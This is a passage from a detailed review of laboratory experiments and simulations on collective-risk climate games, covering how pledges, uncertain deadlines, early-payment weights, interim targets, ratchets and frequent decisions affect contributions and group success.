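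After three ordinary rounds, some groups made new pledges every three rounds. A majority had to approve the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, players who joined paid a penalty of 8 units of money for each unit they produced above their pledge. Some groups also rated one another, and the highest-rated player had a tree planted in their name.

The pledges, penalties and ratings did not reduce production, which averaged between 23.2 and 24.0 units in all six versions of the game, including the one with no agreement. When there was an agreement, between 67 and 89 percent of players joined, and at least 90 percent of their production choices complied with it. But the average pledge was more than 25 units, so most players could comply without changing how much they produced. Without penalties or ratings, a third of pledges were below what the player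 had produced in the first three rounds, compared with fewer than a fifth with penalties alone.

The penalty would have brought production down to the best level if everyone had joined and pledged it, but players could escape the penalty by staying out or by pledging too little restraint. Joining was also voluntary in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, yet 82 percent of players joined the binding negotiation over a single minimum, where joining gave them a way to commit others as well as themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg's case for enforcement therefore depends on what the rules enforce. A fine for breaking a self-chosen pledge is a much weaker tool than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which apply to countries that stay out.

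Production in these groups rose over time even though players had five chances to revise their pledges, so repeated pledging was not enough by itself to stop the rise. The Paris Agreement's ratchet is meant to make each pledge go further than the last, but the rules here did not require that.

### What would count against this view

This view would be hard to defend if changing only the timing changed success rates, with the threshold, the risk of loss and enforcement held constant. The experiments of 2012 and 2014 could not detect such an effect, because participants contributed only once. They show that uncertainty about the threshold matters a great deal, but not that timing matters little. Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested timing more directly by making the deadline uncertain.

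Five of the ten equal groups that Tavoni and colleagues studied without pledges reached the target, compared with only one of ten in the original 2008 experiment, which had the same 50 percent risk, threshold and number of rounds. The main difference in the rules was that the computer made the first three payments in Tavoni's game. Each player then had 14 euros left to pay out of a remaining 34, so finishing was worthwhile at any risk above 41 percent, instead of 50 percent at the start of the original game. This fits the argument that early payments make it easier to finish. But the groups came from different laboratories, and players may have taken the three automatic payments of 2 euros as a guide to what they ought to pay next.

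Timing could still matter under the theory, because contributing nothing remains an equilibrium even when the range of thresholds is narrow, and a series of rounds might help players avoid it. Only four of ten groups removed the risk when the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips. Experimenters could rerun that version with ten rounds of up to two chips each. A higher success rate would suggest that timing helps players coordinate once the incentives are right. If the extra rounds also helped groups succeed with a range of 140 to 160 chips, the result would be much harder to reconcile with the view that timing matters less than a clear threshold, because players should still gain by free-riding in the last round.

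Such a test would need far more groups than most of these experiments had. Ten groups per version are enough to detect a difference as large as the one between a known threshold and a very uncertain one. But an experimenter would need about 40 groups per timetable to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 percent. Finding no significant difference with ten groups per timetable would therefore be very weak evidence that timing doesn't matter.

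## When the end date is uncertain or early contributions count for more

A group that pays nothing until round six can still reach its target if the game is certain to last ten rounds and a late payment counts as much as an early one. Researchers have varied each condition. If late payment is a major cause of failure, groups should succeed more often when something makes them pay earlier.

### Why waiting is riskier without a firm end date

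The most direct test is an experiment in Brussels by Fernández Domingos and colleagues. The control groups had a firm deadline in round ten, while in two other versions a die throw determined when the game ended. In the milder version, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending each round from round eight onwards. In the harsher one, the chance was one in five each round from round six.

In the milder version, the game may end in round eight. A group that starts in round six and contributes the maximum of 24 units a round will have only 72 of the required 120 by then, and one that starts in round five will have 96. To be sure of reaching 120, a group must start by round four, or by round two in the harsher version.

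| Round in which all six start paying the maximum | Round in which they reach 120 | Chance that the milder game lasts that long | Chance that the harsher game lasts that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 100% | 64% |
| 5 | 9 | 67% | 51% |
| 6 | 10 | 44% | 41% |

At a 90 percent risk of loss, a player whose group starts contributing in round six can expect to keep about 10 units in either version with an uncertain deadline, half of what the same plan earns with a firm one. A group that contributes a steady 12 units a round is no safer, because it still reaches its target only in round ten. To be sure of reaching the target in time, a steady group would have to contribute 15 units a round in the milder version and 20 in the harsher one. An uncertain deadline therefore makes waiting less attractive, but it also makes success harder for groups that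 would have contributed steadily.

### Earlier and less equal payments

The experiment had 246 participants in 41 groups. Each participant had to pass a test on the rules before starting. After each round, participants saw what each member of their group had just paid, but not the running total, which they had to estimate.

| | Firm deadline | Milder uncertainty | Harsher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
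| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| When successful groups reached it, on average | Round 10 | Round 8 | Round 8 |
| Players in successful groups who paid less than 20 units | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Players who paid exactly 20 | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| Players who paid more than 20 | 38% | 44% | 50% |

Players paid earlier when the deadline was uncertain, in both failed and successful groups. In the milder version, they kept close to the pace needed to finish by round eight. In the harsher version, they paid even more at the start, but fell short of the pace needed to finish by round six. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to pay so much before they could be sure the others would do the same.

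Successful groups also had more early payers than failed groups, and this gap widened with uncertainty. The researchers defined early payers as players who paid more than 10 units, half the fair share, in the first half of the game. In the harsher version, they counted the first three rounds as the first half, so a player had to pay the maximum in each of those rounds to qualify.

Successful groups divided contributions less equally under the harsher uncertainty. In those groups, 19 percent of players paid exactly their fair share, compared with 44 percent under a firm deadline. One possible reason is that cautious players planned for a short game while others gambled on a long one. A simpler reason may be that nobody needs to pay more once the group reaches its target, so slow payers in a group that finishes early never have to catch up.

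Players in successful groups also seemed to respond more to one another. Under uncertainty, they tended to pay more after a round in which the others had paid more, with correlations of 0.28 in the milder version and 0.27 in the harsher one. In failed groups the correlation was close to zero, and in successful groups with a firm deadline it was slightly negative. This looks like reciprocity, but some of it could come from pooling different groups in the calculation, because a group of generous people would keep paying a lot even if they ignored one another's payments.

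### Whether success changed

The success rates in the three versions do not differ significantly. If an uncertain deadline had no effect, differences at least this large would arise about half the time (p = 0.50). The published article describes success as lower in the harsher version, which is true of these 15 groups but may not hold in general. The data are consistent with a success rate in the harsher version anywhere from 57 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than with a firm deadline. An experiment would need about 90 groups per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 67 to 47 percent.

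Games in the harsher version also happened to end early. The die should have produced an average of ten rounds, but the group counts that Fernández Domingos and colleagues give for each round imply an average of about eight and a half. Eight of the 15 games were over by the end of round seven. The number of decisions recorded for the failed groups implies that their games lasted just over seven rounds on average, so some of them may have failed because their games ended early, even though they were contributing at a pace that would usually have been enough.

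However, both uncertain versions were harder than the control, and groups did better in them than they would have with the control groups' timing. The successful control groups reached 120 units only in round ten. If groups had contributed at that pace when a die decided the final round, about 30 percent would have succeeded in the milder version and 27 percent in the harsher one. The actual rates were 64 and 47 percent. Contributing earlier seems to have made up for most of the added difficulty, even though the success rate was no higher than in the control.

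A simulation by the same researchers shows how reciprocity could help. "Reciprocal" players start by paying 2 units, then pay 4 whenever the other five paid at least 10 in total in the previous round. Six such players reach the target in round six, before any die roll can end the game. "Compensators" pay 4 only when the others have paid little. Six of them need ten rounds, so under uncertainty they fail more often than they succeed. Reciprocal players became more common among the contributors when the deadline was uncertain.

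The simulated success rate barely changed with uncertainty, as in the experiment, but this match is weak support for the simulation. The preprint's method treats a population in which every player contributes 2 units per round as certain to succeed in all three versions. Yet six such players would have contributed only 96 units by the end of round eight, and would fail if the game ended there.

Uncertainty about the deadline did far less damage to cooperation than uncertainty about the threshold did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. One likely reason is that 20 units each is enough whenever players pay it, so they can protect themselves against an early deadline by paying sooner. If the threshold is uncertain, they can protect themselves only by paying more.

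### When early payments count for more

Another way to discourage waiting is to make late payments less effective. Wicker (2025) tested this in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics* with 300 students at Tilburg University, in 60 groups of five. Each player had 36 units, worth 50 cents each, and could pay up to 4 in each of nine rounds. If a group missed the target of 90 units, each player faced a 70 percent risk of losing what they had left.

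In half of the groups, every payment counted equally. In the other half, payments counted 1.5 times in the first three rounds, at face value in the next three and half in the last three. A player who pays 2 units in every round contributes 18 units towards the target in both versions, but with the weights, the group can reach the same total for less by paying early. If all five players pay 4 units in each of the first three rounds, their 60 units count as 90, and each player has spent 12 units instead of 18 and keeps 24.

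| First round of payment, if all then pay as fast as they can | Cost to each player, equal weights | Cost to each player, early payments weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 units | 12 units |
| 2 | 18 units | 14 units |
| 3 | 18 units | 16 units |
| 4 | 18 units | 24 units |
| 5 | 18 units | Target out of reach |

When contributions count equally in every round, a group can wait until round five without having to contribute more in total. When early contributions count for more, waiting until round four doubles the minimum the group must contribute to reach the target, and a group that waits until round five can raise the equivalent of only 70 units.

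Players paid more with the weights from the first round, before anyone could react to anyone else. They paid 2.63 units on average in that round with the weights and 1.85 without them. With the weights, 2 percent of players paid nothing, compared with 9 percent without.

| Average per group | Equal weights | Early payments weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in rounds 1–3 | 27.7 units | 38.4 units |
| Paid in rounds 4–6 | 27.3 units | 24.2 units |
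| Paid in rounds 7–9 | 25.8 units | 16.1 units |
| Total paid | 80.8 units | 78.7 units |
| Total counted towards the target | 80.8 units | 89.9 units |
| Groups that reached the target | 16 of 30 (53%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Earnings per player | 13.1 units | 14.9 units |

Players therefore gave about the same amount in both versions, but gave it sooner when that made it count for more. They earned more as a result (p = 0.02), but with the weights they still paid almost 16 units each on average, when 12 would have been enough if everybody had paid right away.

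The difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. Wicker gives a p-value of 0.26, and a standard test that allows for chance in both versions gives about 0.43. With 30 groups per version and a success rate of 53 percent without the weights, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the weights raised the rate to about 85 percent. Reliably detecting a rise to 63 percent would take nearly 380 groups per version. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 35, so the result does not rule out an effect of early payments.

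The weights may have prevented the worst failures. Groups that failed with equal weights raised no more than 70 units on average. With the weights, group totals clustered close to 90, with a standard deviation of about 5 units, compared with 18 under equal weights. Even so, a group that stopped at 88 faced the same risk as one that stopped at 60.

A higher success rate would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the weights changed the amount needed to reach the target as well as the timing. Players might cooperate more when they can reach the target with 12 units instead of 18, whether or not contributing early helps them trust one another.

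The paper is also an unfinished draft that still contains outline notes and repeats much of its introduction. It calculates expected earnings as if players in failed groups kept 70 percent of their remaining money, but the rules gave them only a 30 percent chance of keeping it. Correcting this with the draft's own averages widens the gap in expected earnings in favour of the weights from about 1.4 units to 2.6. The mistake does not affect the main result for earnings, which uses what players actually received.

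Wicker also ran both versions as an evolutionary simulation. Groups succeeded about 95 percent of the time with equal weights, so unequal weights had almost no room to improve the success rate. It rose to 96 percent, a difference that chance could explain, while average earnings rose from 16.0 to 20.4 units.

The simulated players contributed early even with equal weights, putting in 46.6 of a possible 60 units in the first three rounds. This differs from the waiting that Abou Chakra and Traulsen found at high risk, but fits Hilbe and colleagues' finding that early contributors do well at intermediate risks. The 70 percent risk in Wicker's game may be too low to make waiting the best strategy.

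### When losses may strike before the end

In both of these experiments, players could lose their money only after the last round. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, simulated games in which a loss could come sooner. Most of their games had two players and up to four rounds. A loss could occur in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one chosen at random. Contributions lowered the risk from then on but could not restore money already lost.

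For example, suppose two players have 40 euros each in a two-round game, and each must pay 20 to remove the risk. Until they do, each round carries a 90 percent chance that both lose half of their remaining money. If they pay in round one, each keeps 20 euros. If they wait until round two, they will probably have only 20 euros each, and paying would take all of it. They would then do better to keep their money and face the risk again, so waiting leaves each with about 12 euros on average. If the loss could occur only after round two, waiting would cost them nothing.

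Abou Chakra and colleagues found that waiting succeeded when the loss could come only in the last round and the risk dropped sharply near a threshold. On one of their curves, the risk falls from 73 percent when players have paid in 40 percent of their combined wealth to 27 percent when they have paid in 60 percent. When losses could recur, players made large contributions in the first round. With a single loss in a random round, they gave about as much in total as with a loss in the last round, but at different times. The researchers judge acting quickly to be the more robust strategy in this case too.

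Players also tended to pay early when one was richer than the other. When losses were severe and recurring, rich players gave more than 60 percent of their initial wealth. Players contributed even when a loss would take only part of their money, as long as their payments could noticeably reduce the risk.

These simulations had no human participants, and in most of them the risk fell gradually, so they are better evidence of when players contribute than of how often groups succeed. The simulated players also had many generations to learn how harmful early losses were, whereas real groups may face such losses for the first time.

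Milinski and Innocenti got a less encouraging result with real players in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*. They ran the ten-round game at the University of Nottingham in early 2023, with 540 students in 90 groups. In two of the three versions, everyone in a group that had fallen behind the pace of 12 pounds a round lost money in rounds two, four, six and eight. The loss was 1 pound each time in one version and rose from 1 pound to 16 in the other.

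The control groups paid less than 12 pounds a round until round eight, so this experiment did have a late-payment problem to correct. The threat of losses raised contributions above that pace in some rounds, mostly those when a loss could occur, but they soon fell back. Groups facing these losses reached the final target about as often as the control groups did. The losses gave players a reason to pay earlier but left those who fell behind with less money to pay later, and these effects may have offset each other. In the version with rising losses, each player in a group that missed every check lost 29 of their 40 pounds, which made the final target impossible to reach.

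### When the reward comes much later

The reward for contributing can also come later than the contribution. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) gave players an immediate reason to keep their money and a delayed reason to contribute it. According to UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation*, groups had to raise 120 euros to secure a further 45 euros for each player. If a group fell short, its members were likely to lose this extra money.

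Players received the 45 euros the next day in one version and seven weeks later in another. In a third, the experimenters spent the money on planting oak trees, whose benefits would come over several decades and go mostly to other people. Every group in the tree version failed. Jacquet and colleagues describe the effect of the seven-week delay as weaker.

The incentives explain much of this difference. If the risk of losing the extra money was 90 percent, as in the 2008 game, a player who paid a fair share of 20 euros to a group that then succeeded protected 40.50 euros on average. A seven-week delay would make this a bad bargain only for someone who valued money in seven weeks at less than half its value today. In the tree version, players got no money back for the 20 euros, so paying made sense only for people who valued the trees. Many players contributed at first, but no group reached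 the target.

The tree version therefore changed the reward's timing, its recipients and whether it was money, so it cannot show how a group would behave if its own members were certain to receive 45 euros in thirty years. Tree planting alone probably did not discourage people from contributing, since all 24 equal groups at the Barcelona fair succeeded in a game where their contributions paid for it. But those players kept their leftover money, while players in Jacquet's tree version gave up the 45 euros even if they succeeded.

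Jochem Marotzke, one of the researchers, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection must bring a short-term material benefit to the people who make the effort. The experiment supports the need for a personal benefit more strongly than the need for a quick one, because the seven-week delay reduced cooperation much less than giving the reward to somebody else did.

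### Is late payment what makes groups fail?

Of these changes, only Jacquet's tree version clearly affected the success rate, and it did so by removing the players' own reward. Uncertain deadlines and extra weight for early payments clearly changed when people paid but had no detectable effect on how often groups succeeded. The early losses in Nottingham changed payments only briefly.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that delay causes failure than it may seem, because the control groups in two of the experiments delayed little. Those in Brussels contributed at close to the minimum pace throughout, and those in Tilburg paid almost the same amount in each third of the game. In Brussels, the successful and failed groups with a firm deadline differed mainly in the last two rounds, when the successful groups slightly raised their payments and the failed ones cut them. Those groups failed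 because people gave up or held out near the end, which an earlier start might not have prevented.

A cleaner test would change when players can contribute the most, while keeping the target and the risk of an early end the same. In one version of the ten-round game, players could pay up to 4 euros a round in the first five rounds and up to 2 in the last five. The other version would reverse these limits. In both, groups could raise at most 180 euros, and a fair share would be 20. But a group that had paid nothing by halfway could raise only 60 euros in the first version, compared with the full 120-euro target in the second. If late payment causes failure, groups should succeed more often in the first version, provided that players see the danger in time.

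## Whether interim targets and rising minimums help

Besides changing the end date or the value of early payments, rules can divide the task into stages. Under the 2008 rules, an interim target might require the group to have 60 euros in the account by the end of round five, with a loss for everyone if it falls short. A ratchet might require each player to pay at least as much each round as in the one before. Players could also make smaller payments more often, such as twenty of up to 2 euros instead of ten of up to 4.

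An interim target applies to the group as a whole, so a player who pays nothing can still hope that the others will meet it. A ratchet, or rising minimum, applies to each player separately, so each payment commits that player to paying more later. More frequent payments add no further commitment, but they let players find out sooner whether the others are paying.

### A halfway target for rich and poor players

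Milinski and two co-authors tested an interim target in 2011 with 57 groups of six. Rich players had 40 euros to spend and a separate endowment of 60 euros that they could not spend, while poor players had 20 euros to spend and an endowment of 30. If a group failed to raise 120 euros in ten rounds, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing their endowments, but they always kept their unspent money.

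Contributing to a group that fails lowers a player's expected earnings more here than in the 2008 game, where the player would probably have lost the money anyway. Six poor players together have exactly 120 euros to spend, so they can succeed only if all of them pay in everything. A poor player who pays in everything ends up with 30 euros if the group succeeds and 3 on average if it fails, compared with 23 for paying nothing in a group that fails. Paying the whole share at once therefore makes sense only if the chance of success is at least 74 percent. For a rich player whose group would fail without them, the threshold is 37 percent.

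Half of the versions added an interim target of 60 euros by the end of round five. If a group missed it, each remaining round carried a 20 percent chance of an event that took a tenth of everyone's spending money and endowment. A group that missed the target had a 67 percent chance of at least one such loss. Six poor players needed every euro to reach the final target, so an event before they had finished paying made it impossible.

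| Group | Reached 120 euros, no interim target | Reached 120 euros, interim target | Met the interim target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | All |
| Three rich, three poor | About 60% of 12 | About 67% of 12 | Almost all |
| Six poor players | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | About 60% |

The interim target clearly changed when groups paid. Payments peaked in round five and then dropped, and a significantly larger share of poor and mixed groups had 60 euros by halfway than without the target. The effect on final success is much less certain. If the interim target made no difference to poor groups, a gap as large as the one between none of eight and three of nine would still arise by chance about a fifth of the time. In mixed groups the difference is a single group, and its direction is unclear because the published counts of failed groups (four without the interim target and five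 with it) don't match the published percentages.

Among mixed groups that failed, those with an interim target came closer to the final target, contributing an average of 113 euros instead of 97. Their rich members also paid more than rich players in all-rich groups, which was not the case without an interim target. In the first five rounds, the less the poor members of a group paid, the more its rich members paid. The rich were probably adjusting to the poor more than the poor were holding back because the rich were generous, since poor players paid about as much in mixed groups as in all-poor groups.

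A halfway target may therefore help a group settle who pays what, at least when some members can easily afford more. It also makes finishing less risky. A poor player who has already paid 10 euros needs only a 37 percent chance of success to justify paying the other 10, half the chance they needed at the start. Still, some poor groups that met the interim target missed the final one.

### When missing a milestone can cost everything

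Most groups could recover from the interim penalty in the 2011 study. Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014), in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?*, studied a harsher rule. Groups contributed towards a final target and risked losing everything if they missed it, but missing an interim target could bring the same loss earlier. The researchers varied the size of the milestones, the return on each contribution and the risk of loss. Milestones had some effects, but adding them did not by itself guarantee that groups reached their targets.

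An interim target can make a small early shortfall costly. Suppose the 2008 game were changed so that a group with less than 60 euros after round five faced a 90 percent chance of losing everything at that point. A group with 58 euros would then probably lose everything because it was 2 euros short. Without the interim target, it could have raised the remaining 62 euros quite easily, since six players can pay up to 120 euros in five rounds.

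Half of the high-risk groups in the 2008 experiment reached the final target without a milestone. If 70 percent of groups met a milestone, about 71 percent of those would have to reach the final target to match that success rate. The milestone would have to change behaviour considerably, because the successful groups in 2008 relied on catching up in the last rounds.

A severe milestone gives players a strong reason to pay early, since a single payment can decide whether the group survives to the second half. But everyone paying nothing is still an equilibrium at halfway, for the same reason as at the end. If nobody else pays, one player can contribute at most 20 of the 60 euros needed and would only waste them. The group therefore has to coordinate twice, the first time when its members know least about one another.

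### Repeated losses in Nottingham

Smaller, more frequent penalties might avoid this danger. In the Nottingham experiment reported in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups that had fallen behind at any of four checks lost either 1 pound per player each time, or 1, 4, 8 and then 16 pounds. Many groups still fell behind.

| Interim targets missed | Groups with a constant loss | Groups with rising losses |
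|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 12 |
| One | 7 | 10 |
| Two | 6 | 5 |
| Three | 6 | 0 |
| Four | 2 | 3 |

These losses cost players an average of 1.50 pounds in the first version and 6.30 in the second. Without them, a player who contributed a fair share in a successful group would have taken home 20 pounds. All four groups that missed the last two checks under the rising losses failed to reach the final target. In both versions, though, about as many groups reached it as in the control.

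One reason may be that avoiding a loss matters much less to players who expect to lose their money in the end. Suppose a player in round eight can pay 4 pounds to prevent the 16-pound loss. If the group is sure to reach the final target, paying leaves the player 12 pounds better off. If the group is sure to fail, the player has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping any money, so paying still gains the player an average of only 1.20 pounds. The penalty is therefore the strongest incentive in groups that already expect to succeed, even though they need it least.

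Milinski and Innocenti argue instead that groups failed when they happened to contain too many low payers, and that the losses did not change how many there were. They label players who paid less than 20 pounds over the whole game "extortioners", because the others had to pay more to save the group. About a third of players fell into this category in every version. Round-one payments predicted total payments fairly well (the correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.61), so people seem to have arrived already inclined to pay a lot or a little.

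The experiment cannot establish that extortioners are a fixed type whom nobody can discipline, as the Max Planck Society describes them in *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). Milinski and Innocenti classified players after the game by what they had paid, so the label also covers people who gave up on a failing group or who paid slowly in a group that finished without them. The losses fell equally on everyone, so the experiment did not test disciplining low payers in particular. A player who pays nothing still comes out well ahead of five generous players when each of the six loses 1 pound.

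The checks did make groups more cautious. Groups that exceeded the final target did so by an average of 4.60 pounds in the control, 6.77 with a constant loss and 8.57 with rising losses. Some players apparently paid extra in case others fell short, which protected the group but left its members with less money.

### Milestones that only inform

A milestone could help even without a penalty for missing it, by showing that the group is making progress. Erkal, Koh and Lam, in *Using Milestones as a Source of Feedback in Teamwork*, study groups whose members contribute to a shared project in several steps. In the design that Erkal and colleagues registered in 2022, three players each have 30 tokens to contribute over six rounds, and reaching a milestone brings no reward. Each token contributed earns every member 0.4 tokens, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

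Some groups see the running total after each round. Others learn only whether it has passed a multiple of 15 tokens, and others only whether it has passed a multiple of 30. If each player in a 30-token group gives 9 tokens in the first round, the account holds 27, but the players get the same message as if they had given nothing. This could discourage people who contribute only when others do. It could also protect a group after a slow start, because its members cannot see how slow it was.

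The 2011 and Nottingham experiments changed information and penalties together, but the comparison can separate their effects. Players in both experiments already saw every payment, so an interim target gave them little new information about the others. It added a shared date by which to be on course and a penalty for missing it.

### Why a ratchet makes players start low

With a ratchet, the amount a player pays in one round becomes the minimum they must pay in the next. For example, suppose two players each receive 10 euros in each of two rounds. Every euro paid into a common account gives each player 75 cents, so paying a euro costs the payer 25 cents and gives the other player 75. One player is willing to cooperate but doesn't know whether the partner will match their payments or pay nothing. If the partner matches the first payment, both will pay 10 euros in round two; otherwise, the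 cooperative player will pay only the minimum.

| First payment | Gain if the partner matches it | Loss if the partner pays nothing, no ratchet | Loss if the partner pays nothing, ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 10 euros | 2.50 euros | 5 euros |
| 1 euro | 5.50 euros | 0.25 euros | 0.50 euros |

If the chance of a cooperative partner is 40 percent, opening with 10 euros earns a player 2.50 euros on average without a ratchet, and opening with 1 euro earns 2.05; with a ratchet, opening with 10 euros earns 1 euro, and opening with 1 euro earns 1.90. The ratchet doubles the loss from trusting an uncooperative partner, because a player who pays 10 euros and gets nothing in return has to pay another 10. Opening with 10 euros is therefore the better choice only when the chance of a cooperative partner is above one-half with a ratchet, compared with one-third without one.

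A ratchet also offers some protection against dishonest partners, which this example leaves out. Without a ratchet, a dishonest partner could pay 10 euros in round one to win the other player's trust and then pay nothing in round two. A ratchet should therefore work better among players who fear that others will reduce their contributions than among those who fear that others will never start contributing.

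Ratchets also affect behavior outside the laboratory. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, cite a study by Amano and Ohashi of the Japanese television market. The regulator required future televisions to be at least as energy-efficient as the best model sold in a base year. Manufacturers held back on efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient models.

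### What happened when contributions could not fall

Gallier and Sturm tested ratchets with 340 people in groups of four. In each of five periods, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to contribute. There was no threshold, and each additional token a player gave cost them more than the last. A selfish player would do best to give 15 tokens per period, while the group would do best if everyone gave 90. Gallier and Sturm measured cooperation on a scale where 15 tokens is 0 percent and 90 is 100 percent.

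Some groups could contribute freely. In others, a player's contribution could not fall from one period to the next, or had to rise each time. Each group played the five-period game five times.

| Average cooperation | No ratchet | Contributions may not fall | Contributions must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 49% | 11% | 10% |
| Last period | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| All periods | 40% | 22% | 20% |

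With the ratchet, cooperation rose after the first period instead of falling. But players started so low that total contributions were about 30 percent lower than without it. Purely selfish players would have given the same total in all three versions, so the loss came from people who would otherwise have cooperated.

Fear of free-riders seems to be a large part of the reason. Players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game cooperated less in the next, by about 7 percentage points when contributions could not fall and 9 when they had to rise. There was almost no such effect without a ratchet. When contributions had to rise, average cooperation also fell as players gained experience, from 35 percent in the first game to 10 percent in the fifth.

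Several earlier experiments found that ratchets or rising requirements helped, and Gallier and Sturm discuss why their result differs. Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001) let players revise their pledges continuously until time ran out, and only the final pledge counted. People contributed more when they could raise pledges but not lower them. Players could start with a tiny pledge and raise it within seconds, and a high pledge did not force them to pay again in the next period. The ban on lowering pledges mainly stopped people from withdrawing at the last moment.

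Ye and colleagues (2020) used a game in which everyone had to contribute a required amount to earn a bonus. Groups did especially well when the requirement started low and rose gradually. The experimenters set the schedule in advance, so players could not keep later requirements down by contributing less at the start. This differs from a rising minimum that each player sets through their own behaviour, although people often call both a "ratchet".

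### A ratchet in the ten-round game

Gallier and Sturm's experiment and the two that build on it had no final threshold. The 2008 game had one, and if a ratchet on payments were added to it, a player who paid 2 euros in round one would have to pay at least 2 in every later round, for a total of at least 20, the fair share. A player who opened with 4 euros would have to pay 4 in every round and would end up with nothing.

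A ratchet allows only six of the 8,953 ways to spread 20 euros over ten rounds, and none of the six is ever ahead of a pace of 2 euros a round. They range from 2 euros in every round to nothing in the first five rounds and 4 euros in each of the last five. The ratchet would therefore permit the late payment that people worry about in this game, and it would penalise anyone who tried to set an example by paying more at the start.

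A ratchet on the running total would be harmless, since payments in the game are irreversible and the total can never fall. The problem is applying the minimum to each new payment. Anyone designing a staged commitment for a task with a fixed total needs to distinguish these two rules, because a player who has done their share early should be free to stop.

### Adding a minimum for everyone

If players start low because they fear free-riders, a guarantee that everyone will start higher should help. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect in the voluntary provision*, tested this in the same five-period game. Before the first period, each player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the group's minimum. After that, no player could lower their contribution.

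When the minimum was binding, a player could propose a high figure without risk, as with Schmidt and Ockenfels's common minimum. In the non-binding version, players saw the group's minimum but could contribute less.

| Version | Groups | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 39 | 38% |
| Ratchet alone | 37 | 25% |
| Ratchet with non-binding minimum | 18 | 34% |
| Ratchet with binding minimum | 22 | 49% |

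The binding minimum doubled cooperation compared with the ratchet alone (p = 0.0002). The non-binding minimum had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.17), but 18 groups were too few to tell whether a gain of 10 percentage points was real.

Cooperation was similar in the first of the five games, at 49 percent with the non-binding minimum and 42 percent with the binding one. By the fifth game, it had fallen to about 30 percent in the non-binding groups and risen to 55 percent in the binding groups. Players in the non-binding groups were by then contributing less, on average, than the minimum they had just chosen. People who saw others ignore the minimum stopped following it themselves, so a short trial could have made an unenforced minimum look successful.

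The experiment is weaker evidence about the ratchet itself. Alt and colleagues took 30 of the 39 groups without a ratchet and 27 of the 37 with one from Gallier and Sturm's data. In the 19 new groups alone, cooperation was again lower with the ratchet, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not test a binding minimum without a ratchet, so the common minimum may account for all of the 11-percentage-point improvement over free contributions (p = 0.095).

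### More decisions, smaller steps

Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) compared a ratchet with more frequent decisions in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*. They put 368 people in 92 groups of four. In each of five rounds, every player received 100 tokens, and each token contributed earned half a token for every member of the group. A selfish player would contribute nothing, but the group would do best if everyone contributed everything. Again there was no threshold and no risk of losing the tokens players kept.

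In some groups, players made one decision per round. In others, they made five, each time seeing what the other players had given and choosing whether to add more. Half of the groups in each format also had a ratchet rule, under which a player could not give less in total in a round than in the previous round.

| Version | Tokens given in round one | Tokens given in round five | Average per round |
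|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

More frequent decisions almost doubled contributions, with or without a ratchet (p < 0.001 in both cases). They raised each player's average earnings from about 132 tokens a round to 160. The ratchet made no significant difference to average contributions in either format. It again led players to start low and finish high, and this time the two effects roughly cancelled out.

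A player who gives 20 tokens loses 10 of them if nobody else gives anything. With five decisions per round, the player can stop there. With a ratchet and one decision per round, the player has to give at least 20 tokens in each of the other four rounds, and loses at least 50 in all. As Schelling argued, frequent decisions let players risk less to find out whether others will give. A ratchet increases that risk.

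People react more strongly to disappointment than to generosity. In the groups with one decision per round and no ratchet, players who had given more than the others cut their next contribution by an average of 17.2 tokens, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Any large gap between players therefore lowers the group's contributions. Smaller steps keep the gaps small, so fewer players have a reason to give less.

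### What the simulations predicted

Gallier and colleagues simulated the same game with groups drawn from a population in which half never contributed and half were conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators cut their contributions sharply when others gave less than they did, and raised them more slowly when others gave more. Whether either rule would help depended on how much the players gave at the start, so the simulations could not predict it. They did show how much players could hold back before a rule stopped helping.

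Simulated players had to open with about 41 percent of what they gave without a ratchet for the ratchet to match free contributions. The real players opened with 45 percent, and the two totals were almost equal, as the simulation implies. Simulated players had to give about 16 percent as much in the first of five small decisions as in a single large one for the totals to match. In the first decision of an average round, the real players gave 38 percent as much as players with one decision per round gave in their first round. The five contributions shrank with each decision but added up to far more than the single contribution.

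This agreement makes the explanation more plausible, but some of the supporting evidence follows from dividing contributions into smaller amounts. Gallier and colleagues find that players' contributions differed much less from those of the rest of their group when they made five decisions per round instead of one. The middle half of these differences spanned 5.8 tokens with five decisions and 35 with one. But dividing every contribution into five equal parts would reduce 35 to 7 even if nobody behaved differently.

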